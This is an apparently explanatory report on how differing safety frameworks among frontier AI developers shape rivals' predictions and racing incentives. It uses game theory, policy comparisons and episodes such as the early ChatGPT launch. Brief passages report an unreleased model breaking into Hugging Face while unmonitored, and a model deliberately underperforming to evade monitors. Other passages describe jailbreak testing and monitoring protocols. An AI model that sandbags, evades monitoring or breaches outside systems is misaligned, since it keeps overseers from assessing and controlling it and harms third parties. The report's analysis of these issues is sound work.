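# How differing safety standards among rival AI developers affect predictability and stability

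## What developers' safety standards are and what it means to predict a rival

An AI developer's safety standards are the rules and habits it uses to decide what dangers to look for in a new model, how to look for them, and when to release it. No two leading developers have quite the same standards. A common worry is that these differences make rivals hard to predict, and that a developer that cannot predict its rivals will assume the worst and cut corners to keep up.

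Only a few companies or state bodies are frontier developers, meaning that they train AI models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. The leading ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, and those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Governments regulate these developers, buy from them and sometimes sponsor them, and some officials describe the contest as one between nations. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the American government's AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title, and a commission that in 2024 advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. It also cites Seán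 Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to build AGI, which would mean that some people in the American government had misread their main rival.

### What a standard consists of

Much of what outsiders know about a developer's standards comes from its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it does when a model shows them. Typically the developer names a danger, such as help with making biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September of that year. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies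 promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, nine of them with capability thresholds and eight with conditions for halting development. None of the twelve companies is from mainland China. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

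A framework is the part of a developer's safety standard that it has written down for others to see. The full standard has three parts, and a bakery that sells to people with nut allergies has all three.

*Safety doctrine* is a developer's view of which risks matter, how much risk is acceptable and what a rival's conduct permits it to do. By analogy, one baker thinks any trace of nuts is unacceptable, while another thinks a warning label is enough and that he can leave it off if the shop across the street does.

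A developer's *testing regime* covers which tests it runs, when it runs them, how hard it tries to draw out the model's full abilities, and who checks the results. Drawing out those abilities is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, extra tools, repeated attempts or further training. A developer that does too little elicitation may mistake a capable model for a harmless one.

A *deployment rule* sets the condition a model must meet before the developer uses it internally or releases it, and says who may have access. A bakery would have a similar rule if it let no cake leave the kitchen until a swab test for contamination came back clean.

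One part of a developer's safety standards can be strong while another is weak. A developer with a strict doctrine and weak tests can release a dangerous model believing it is safe. A rival who sees only the release cannot tell whether the developer accepted the danger or missed it, and the two call for different responses.

### Predictability, and the 2019 case for cooperation

Predictability is how well a developer can forecast what a rival will build, test, release or halt, and under what conditions. The conditions matter most. For example, knowing whether a rival would hold back a model if tests showed it could break into a power company's network is much more useful than knowing that the rival will release something in the spring. A misreading is a false belief about a rival's capability, safeguards, rules or intentions that a developer forms from evidence the rival gave or withheld.

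A developer can be predictable without being safe. For example, a company that releases every model on the day training ends is very easy to predict, but it leaves no time to test the finished model before release.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, explains why a developer's safety might depend on what it expects of others. It considers how the ordinary reasons for making a safe product (customers, lawsuits, regulators) hold up in a race where the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. A company that cuts its safety work gains speed, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut theirs too, and the companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. The paper defines cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level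 of investment in responsible development while competing as hard as ever on everything else.

Five conditions make such cooperation more likely. The first is trust, meaning a high probability that the other side will cooperate too. The other four are large gains if everyone cooperates, large losses if nobody does, little harm to a company that cooperates alone, and little gain for one that cheats. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for a wider public, explains trust as confidence that other companies will work towards "a similar standard of safety". It uses the European rule against lead solder to show how cooperating alone can do a company little harm. Manufacturers had to stop using lead to sell in the EU, so a firm that kept using it did little harm to the others. A company that visibly loses trust in another gives that company a reason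 to distrust it in return, which is why Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness of errors and misinterpretations.

The argument needs at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and its originators concede that companies that enter a market later often do better. Their model also assumes that each company perfectly understands the other's actions and assertions. They call this a shortcoming because in practice it may be unclear whether a company is living up to an agreement. This limit is more serious for any claim about misreading, since the model includes trust but not mistakes about what a rival has done.

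A less cautious company sees less danger in cutting back on safety, so a more cautious rival expects it to do so, trusts it less, and is more afraid of it getting ahead. Differing standards can damage trust because each company understands the other correctly, and in that case better information would not restore that trust.

### Three kinds of stability

People who say that differing standards make AI competition "unstable" may have any of three things in mind.

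Stability of the race concerns whether competition pushes safeguards down, as in the spiral of trimming. Stability of restraint means that no developer gains by dropping its safeguards or speeding up, and that a small error or shock does not end the restraint. Crisis stability concerns whether an incident provokes rash action. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give an example in which a state wrongly concludes that its opponent is training its most advanced system in a certain data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work, and considers firing missiles at the building.

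High safety standards, predictability and stability do not always occur together. Two developers with no safeguards, each expecting none from the other, may be in a stable position because neither has any safeguards left to cut. Restraint in quiet times also doesn't guarantee calm in a crisis, when a lot depends on how badly a developer would be hurt by misjudging its rival. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examines why states that want peace arm against each other. It argues that a state that is easy to destroy has reason to attack "at the slightest provocation", while one that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for a troublemaker on the Continent to show his intentions because it was an island, but Austria could not because it had strong powers on its borders.

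### When a false belief changes what a developer does

Suppose developer A wrongly comes to believe that developer B is cutting its safeguards. Whether this belief changes what A does depends on the payoffs, and game theory has two standard cases.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use it to describe how advocates of racing see the contest between nations, and it also fits two companies. Racing means putting speed first and accepting less safety. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

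| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) points out that this reasoning requires only that each player know its own payoffs.

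The second case is the assurance game, or stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers his share of the stag, but a hunter whose partner wanders off after a hare goes hungry. Here is the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think fits AI:

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
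| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A's best move is to do whatever B does. The game has two equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player gains by changing its move alone. In the first, both hold back, and in the second, both race. Both players prefer the first, but which one they reach depends on what each believes the other will do.

Under a rule from Askell and colleagues, A should hold back if it expects a higher payoff from doing so than from racing. Both expected payoffs depend on p, the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the assurance game, A should hold back if 5p > 3p + 1(1 − p), which is true whenever p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is 3p > 4p + 2(1 − p), which is impossible to meet because it requires p to be above 2 and a probability can't exceed 1.

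Suppose B actually intends to hold back, and A initially puts the chance of this at 80 percent. In the assurance game, A expects 4.0 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so it holds back. Then A misinterprets one of B's releases and lowers its estimate to 20 percent. It now expects 1.0 from holding back and 1.4 from racing, so it races. B gets 0 until it races too, and then each gets 1. Because of A's false belief, each has lost 4 of its 5 points, although neither wanted to race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same mistake changes nothing because A was already racing.

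Assurance games differ in how sure a player must be of its partner before restraint is the better choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who catches a hare gets 3 whatever his partner does, and one who waits for the stag alone gets 0. A hunter should therefore wait for the stag only if he is more than 75 percent sure that his partner will too. Such figures don't estimate anything about real developers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to treat their own numbers as little more than a ranking of outcomes.

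Jervis lists reasons a hunter might doubt a partner who also prefers stag. The partner may not understand the situation, may lack self-control when a rabbit runs past, or may distrust a third hunter. Voicing such a suspicion makes matters worse, because the others then have reason to expect the person who voiced it to defect. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today may take the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. A developer short of money is plausibly in a similar position.

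Which game AI developers are in is open to dispute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn the first table into the second in three steps. They lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because of catastrophic risks; they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser; and they raise the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation could add value. The last step matters because without it, a developer certain of its rival's restraint would be indifferent between holding back and racing. All three steps are judgements, and someone who expects the first company or country to reach AGI to take everything will reject them and keep the prisoner's dilemma.

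A repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Developers release many models, and a company that expects retaliation next year has less to gain from cheating this year. Its best choice then depends on what it believes its rival will do. But Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress would make the contest more like a single round, which would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

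Planners can also misunderstand the game they are playing. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if Britain built, if Russia built and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the possibility that neither would.

### The claim as four premises

The claim that differing safety standards make AI competition less predictable and less stable is really a chain, with a proposed remedy at the end:

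1. Developers' standards differ in ways that matter to their rivals.
2. The differences cause rivals to misread one another.
3. Misreading leads to less safe conduct.
4. Shared tests or common rules reduce misreading at an acceptable cost.

The 2019 argument supports the third premise most strongly, since a developer that underestimates a rival's willingness to cooperate has less reason to cooperate itself. It offers some support for the fourth, because OpenAI recommends more transparency and joint work on safety benchmarks as ways to build trust. It provides little evidence about whether differences in standards cause developers to misread their rivals.

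The following sections test the premises against developers' documents, recorded episodes, formal models, an experiment and the history of other industries. The second premise needs particular care because the remedy depends on it. If rivals fully understand how their standards differ, there is no mistake for a shared test to correct, so it will not calm anyone that way. Common rules might still help, but only by changing what developers gain from racing.

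## How the leading developers' standards differ

A difference between two developers' safety standards matters to rivals if it would lead the developers to treat the same model differently. The largest such difference between Anthropic and OpenAI concerns cyberattacks. OpenAI must strengthen its safeguards once a model reaches a set level of hacking ability, while Anthropic's policy has no such threshold. The two companies set almost the same threshold for help with known biological weapons.

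### Anthropic and OpenAI side by side

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth of 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) changes less often. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still used it to classify its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. The OpenAI column below also includes practices from the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November.

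| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Wording of the thresholds | One threshold for each danger, such as an ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a known weapon | Two levels for each danger: a High model adds significantly to an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a new route |
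| When testing is due | A risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model | Before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release |
| Does internal use count? | Yes, if the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones; Anthropic then has 30 days to publish an analysis | Yes; a Critical model needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI monitors all internal use that involves tools |
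| Outside testing | Compulsory outside review only if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information, or if the company's oversight trust asks for it | Outside testers tried to get round Astra's safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; some decisions also need the board and the trust | OpenAI may consult its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees decisions |
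| What follows when a model crosses a threshold | Anthropic applies the safeguards in its own plan and recommends stricter ones to the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |

Anthropic keeps two lists of safeguards, one for what it plans to do regardless of other companies and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on spotting such weapons early. Its recommendation to the industry is harder to meet, as it asks developers to make a strong argument that even a well-funded group could not get dangerous help by tricking the model or stealing it. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if other developers don't, because it fears that careful developers would fall behind careless ones.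 A rival that assumes Anthropic will follow its own recommendations will therefore expect more caution than the company has promised.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out its policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic calls this outside review an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

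A company can also miss its own deadlines. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Some of its tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try a task several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. A rival who had read only the original policy would have expected more frequent tests than Anthropic later required.

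### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

In its newest survey, from December 2025, METR checked twelve policies for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and a timetable for tests. This table combines some of the results with wording METR quotes from three of the policies.

| | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks; loss of control |
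| Wording of the thresholds | The level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Numerical scores on tests |
| Timetable for tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commitment to draw out full ability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No |

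Google DeepMind covers the widest range of dangers, including harmful manipulation and misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. By contrast, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in April 2025, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. A model that could convince millions of voters of a false story might therefore trigger stronger safeguards at Google DeepMind without reaching any threshold at OpenAI.

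xAI relies heavily on test scores, which ought to make it easier to predict. A rival could run the same test on a released model and see which side of the line it falls on. But METR quotes xAI's policy as a set of thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so even a clear score leaves its response uncertain.

Any of these companies may have changed its policy since December 2025, and Anthropic has. METR's survey describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and lists cyber operations among the threats that version covered. Someone relying on the survey today would expect Anthropic's policy to deal with cyberattacks, but version 3.4 sets no threshold for them.

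The survey includes no mainland Chinese companies, so it has no policy from DeepSeek or Alibaba to compare with these. Either company might test its models very carefully without publishing the results.

### OpenAI's rules after August 2026

During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

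On August 18, OpenAI announced changes that Constantin called a rewrite of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the word "evolve". Many of the changes were already under way. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its test environments and begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It had also introduced detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. If the system flags a serious breach and staff cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the monitored models.

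OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn such practices into fixed rules. By November, it was saying that responsible developers should train frontier models without live internet access, and it required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

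To know OpenAI's standards that autumn, a rival therefore had to read a series of blog posts alongside the April 2025 framework. OpenAI (2026) had also published a separate document in May to cover new legal duties, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The changes in OpenAI's practice between July and November were probably larger than some of the differences between its framework and those of other companies. They made OpenAI more careful, but also harder to predict accurately from its older rules.

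### One model under three policies

Suppose that a company has trained a model that is very good at hacking and moderately good at biology. Four things are true of it:

- Told only to steal data from a well-defended bank, it can invent a new kind of attack and carry it out alone.
- It can significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon, but it cannot replace the few specialists able to design a new one.
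- Its safeguards against biological misuse hold up in tests, but skilled testers regularly get past its safeguards against hacking.
- Anyone can already download another model that is almost as good at hacking.

What the company may do with this model depends on whose policy it follows.

**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical in cybersecurity. The first is that the model can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them. The second, which the bank robbery meets, is that the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

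The model reaches High on biology because it gives novices meaningful help with known threats. To reach Critical, it would have to be able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. OpenAI could release a model at High once its biological safeguards worked, as they do here. But it also has to protect the model during development and reduce the cyber risk sufficiently before release. OpenAI would have to withhold a model whose cyber safeguards testers regularly defeat.

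The model crosses Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons, so the company must keep its existing protections. These include filters that block dangerous requests, checks on trusted users who get exemptions, and constant attempts to find jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards). The protections work in this example. The model does not cross the threshold for novel weapons, and Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

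Under its policy, Anthropic may therefore release the model despite its weak safeguards against hacking. It must publish an analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic's staff also rely heavily on the model and give it access to sensitive systems, the threshold for sabotage may apply, since a misaligned model that can hack could do more damage. Anthropic might well keep the model back anyway, as the policy allows, so a rival can work out what Anthropic is permitted to do without knowing what it will do.

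Under the policy that METR quotes, Meta considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Since anyone can download a model that is almost as good at hacking, the natural reading is that this one would not, so Meta would put it in a lower category based on how much extra help it gives. Without the downloadable model, this one could reach the critical threshold, and Meta would have to stop development if it could not reduce the risk. Meta applies the same test to biology, so that result could also depend on what attackers can already get elsewhere.

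The leading developers could run identical tests, agree on every score, and still disagree about whether to release the model, because they disagree about which abilities should hold a model back. A shared test would help a rival forecast this decision only if the rival also knew each company's rules.

### Astra and Opus 5.5

Two models released in September 2026 show how the rules work in practice. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It then gathered more evidence. OpenAI reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in browser software that had become public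 more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on September 1 and released it two days later. The classification led to a delay of several weeks to parts of the model's development and release, tighter security inside the company, and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of prompts meant to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

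Whether 91.5 percent is enough is a matter of judgement. OpenAI considered it sufficient in combination with its other layers of protection. Another developer could have used the same threshold for when a model becomes dangerous and still delayed release because of the remaining 8.5 percent. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about version 2, criticises the framework for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

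Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. It classed the model at CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. Astra's rating is similar. Notebookcheck reports that its biological and chemical risk level is High, one step below Critical.

The labels are much less comparable on hacking. Opus 5.5's "CB-1" label concerns only chemistry and biology, so it would be the same even if the model could hack as well as Astra, which is labeled "Critical". The two labels therefore don't show which model is the better hacker.

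Even a developer that knows a threshold exactly can have trouble telling whether its model has crossed it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research at the time, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a related problem with Astra. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. A rival that sees only the developer's final classification has even less evidence for judging whether it is correct.

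### Which differences are only differences of wording

Some differences are only in wording. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for known weapons, concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's High threshold concerns meaningful help to novices with a basic relevant background. It is hard to think of a model that would clearly meet one threshold but not the other.

The reverse also happens, and is more likely to mislead. Here is what "critical" can mean, going by the policies that METR quotes:

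- At OpenAI, a model with Critical biological ability can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological weapon without human help.
- At Microsoft, a model also counts as critical if it makes it significantly easier for a low-skilled person to make and use a known weapon, which OpenAI would normally class as High.
- At Google DeepMind, a "Critical Capability Level" is any level at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

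A Microsoft employee who hears that a rival's model is "not critical" for biology could underestimate how dangerous it is. A glossary would prevent this kind of mistake without requiring any company to change its conduct.

The companies use different baselines when they measure how much help a model gives. OpenAI's High level for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind's first threshold for weapons assumes no generative AI. These choices matter because the same model appears more helpful when compared with weaker tools. A glossary would do less to resolve differences in baselines than differences in terminology.

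With a fixed baseline, a model does not seem less dangerous just because another developer has released a similar one. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" seems to allow a model to be judged less dangerous for that reason, although the company might interpret it differently. Under the first reading, two equally capable models could fall into different categories because one came out six months later. A rival trying to forecast Meta's next release would then also have to forecast every other developer's releases.

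Which dangers a company's standard covers also affects its conduct. Anthropic has no cyber threshold and OpenAI has no manipulation threshold, so each may do something that another company has committed not to do without stronger safeguards. The stage at which safeguards begin also affects conduct. A company that protects a dangerous model only from the day of release has done nothing about what the model might do, or how an employee might use it, in the months before.

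### How outside assessors compare the developers

METR mainly records whether a policy contains each of nine elements. In December 2025, the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine, while xAI's had six. The rarest element was a commitment to draw out a model's full ability in tests, which only seven of the twelve companies made. METR originated such policies, so it may be inclined to think that having one matters. Its counts are easy to check against the documents, but it counts vague and strict promises equally.

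The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long called for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI, gives grades instead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes the institute's July 2026 index, for which seven outside reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and the European company Mistral failed. The industry scored lowest on existential safety, which covers measures to keep a very capable system under human control. The reviewers also said the top four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

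The grades are based largely on public information, along with a survey that five of the nine companies completed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond, and all three companies that failed were among these four. Because the grades depend on disclosure, it is hard to tell whether those three have weak safeguards or have decent ones and said too little about them.

The reviewers include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, who are both seriously worried about advanced AI. Less worried reviewers might have given every company higher grades, but this alone would not change the ranking. The ranking could change if reviewers accepted Mistral's argument that the index penalises its approach to safety. Mistral publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that customers can adapt the models and add their own safety controls.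 Reviewers who accepted the argument would judge some of Mistral's safeguards by what its customers do, though others would object that a careless customer can leave those safeguards out.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six systems of governance, from the oversight of software used in criminal sentencing to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost judges the voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design of the six, but made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns in them as hypotheses. If Rost is right about the voluntary commitments, what the developers' policies all lack may matter more than how they differ.

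### The case that the frameworks agree on essentials

The companies arguably agree on what matters most and differ only in the details. All twelve companies in METR's survey describe safeguards for release, some form of accountability and a way to update their policy. Eleven commit to protecting model weights from theft. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the dangers that appear most often. Anthropic and OpenAI both consider what a model can do inside the company as well as after release.

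The comparison works well for known biological weapons but badly for hacking, where OpenAI has a rule about staircases and Anthropic's code does not mention them. Both companies might still build good staircases, and a rival would learn more by watching what they did than by reading only their codes.

OpenAI seems to think that developers' existing frameworks have too little in common. On November 30, 2026, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. If the existing frameworks already led every developer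 to stop at the same point, pausing would have put OpenAI at much less of a disadvantage.

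## When one developer misreads another

Rival AI developers could have different safety standards without misreading one another, as long as they know about the differences. A French driver in England has to drive on the other side of the road, but this rarely causes a crash because he knows about it. Some other factor is needed to explain why different standards would lead developers to misread one another, and the obvious candidate is secrecy.

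### Same or different, published or secret

Suppose developers A and B have each just trained a model that is very good at hacking. B's rule is to hold such a model back until its safeguards work. A either follows the same rule or releases such a model at once with a warning to customers. A may publish its rule or keep it secret. B wants to forecast what A will do next month.

| | A publishes its rule | A keeps its rule secret |
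|---|---|---|
| A has the same rule as B | B expects A to wait, and is right | B must guess. It is right if it assumes A is like itself, and wrong if it assumes the worst |
| A has a different rule | B expects A to release, and is right | B must guess. It is wrong if it assumes A is like itself, and right if it assumes the worst |

B misreads A's rule only when A keeps it secret, and this can happen even when the two rules are identical. Misreading an identical rule may also do more harm than missing a real difference. If both developers would have waited but B assumes A won't, B may rush out its own model unnecessarily. If A is less careful than B but B assumes otherwise, B waits and falls somewhat behind, but it hasn't cut any of its safety work.

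Differences in rules still matter in one way, because they prevent a developer from predicting its rivals by asking what it would do itself. That method works fairly well when everyone follows the same rule, even if nobody publishes anything.

Publication is less straightforward in practice than in the left-hand column. B has to understand A's rule, which is harder when developers define the same term differently, as Microsoft and OpenAI do with "critical". B also has to believe that A will follow the rule, and a rule that leaves A a lot of discretion may not determine what A will do. Even then, B can't learn from the rule how capable A's model is.

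### Mistakes, lies and disagreements

If developer A deliberately misleads developer B, B's belief is just as wrong as if it had misunderstood an honest statement. Clearer wording can fix a misunderstanding, but if A is lying, B needs some way to check the facts for itself.

B may also understand A perfectly and still think A is reckless. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree in this way about accounting, according to a Reuters story that Inside Retail republished in June 2026. If a customer pays $100 to use Claude and $20 of it goes to Amazon, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue, while under OpenAI's method it would count $80. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. OpenAI already understands the method it objects to, so more information would not end the disagreement.

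Outsiders can find it hard to tell a lie from a misunderstanding. A critic in the forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier. The leaders may have misled people, changed their minds, or expressed a vague hope that listeners took for a promise. One commenter in a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* knew of the policy because an Anthropic employee had described "something like" it in conversation, and outsiders have no text to check when a policy is passed on this way.

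In a 1976 book, Robert Jervis described how honest mistakes can reinforce each other. A state that arms out of fear knows it means no harm and assumes its neighbours know this too. When a neighbour arms in response, the state sees hostility, because it thinks the neighbour has nothing to fear. It arms further, the neighbour reasons the same way, and each becomes more certain that the other is dangerous. Jervis also argued that leaders tend to see a rival's behaviour as more planned and coordinated than it is. But he did not think every conflict was a spiral of this sort, because some states really are aggressive, and treating one of them as merely frightened is also a misperception.

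Finding the same thing among AI developers would require an episode in which differing standards led a developer to believe something false about a rival, and the developer then behaved differently.

### ChatGPT and the rumour about Anthropic

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. According to the Reuters story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. One person remembered the order as "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. It had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, together with its GPT-4 model, so the rumour may have brought the launch forward by about four months.

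The rumour was true. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, but its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the company decided to use the model for safety research rather than release it. If Altman thought Claude was about to come out, he was probably wrong. Reuters does not report that he thought so, and he may have wanted to get ahead of a product that Anthropic would launch sooner or later.

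Anthropic published this explanation in March 2023, over three months after ChatGPT came out. So at the time of the rumour, the two companies seem to have had different views about when to release a chatbot, and Anthropic had not publicly explained its own. A company that would release a finished chatbot might easily assume that its rival would too. The episode is therefore a plausible case of misreading caused by differing standards, but this interpretation depends on what Altman expected Anthropic to do, and evidence of that is missing.

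Anthropic added that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT presumably helped narrow it. If OpenAI did rush to release ChatGPT because it expected Anthropic to release a chatbot, it gave Anthropic a reason to release one.

Other accounts give explanations for the launch that don't involve Anthropic. Willison (2025) quotes a February 2023 Forbes article, according to which OpenAI had shelved the chatbot to work on more specialised products, then returned to it in November after those failed to catch on inside the company. According to OODA Loop, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting debating whether to release ChatGPT, and that Altman favoured "just trying it".

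All of these could be true, since a company can have several reasons to release a product. But Reuters' version depends on four unnamed people who spoke more than three years later, during a bitter feud between the two companies. Even if they remembered correctly, their account is about speed and does not establish that OpenAI skipped any particular safety test to meet the deadline.

### Claude Mythos Preview: caution or marketing?

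On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected technology and security companies because the model was so good at hacking. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to release a new model this way. A rival could interpret the decision as caution or as an advertisement for the model's power.

Altman publicly treated it as an advertisement. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast and suggested that the hype was a way to keep advanced AI in the hands of a select few. He runs a competing company and had good reason to belittle the product, so the remark is weak evidence of what he privately believed.

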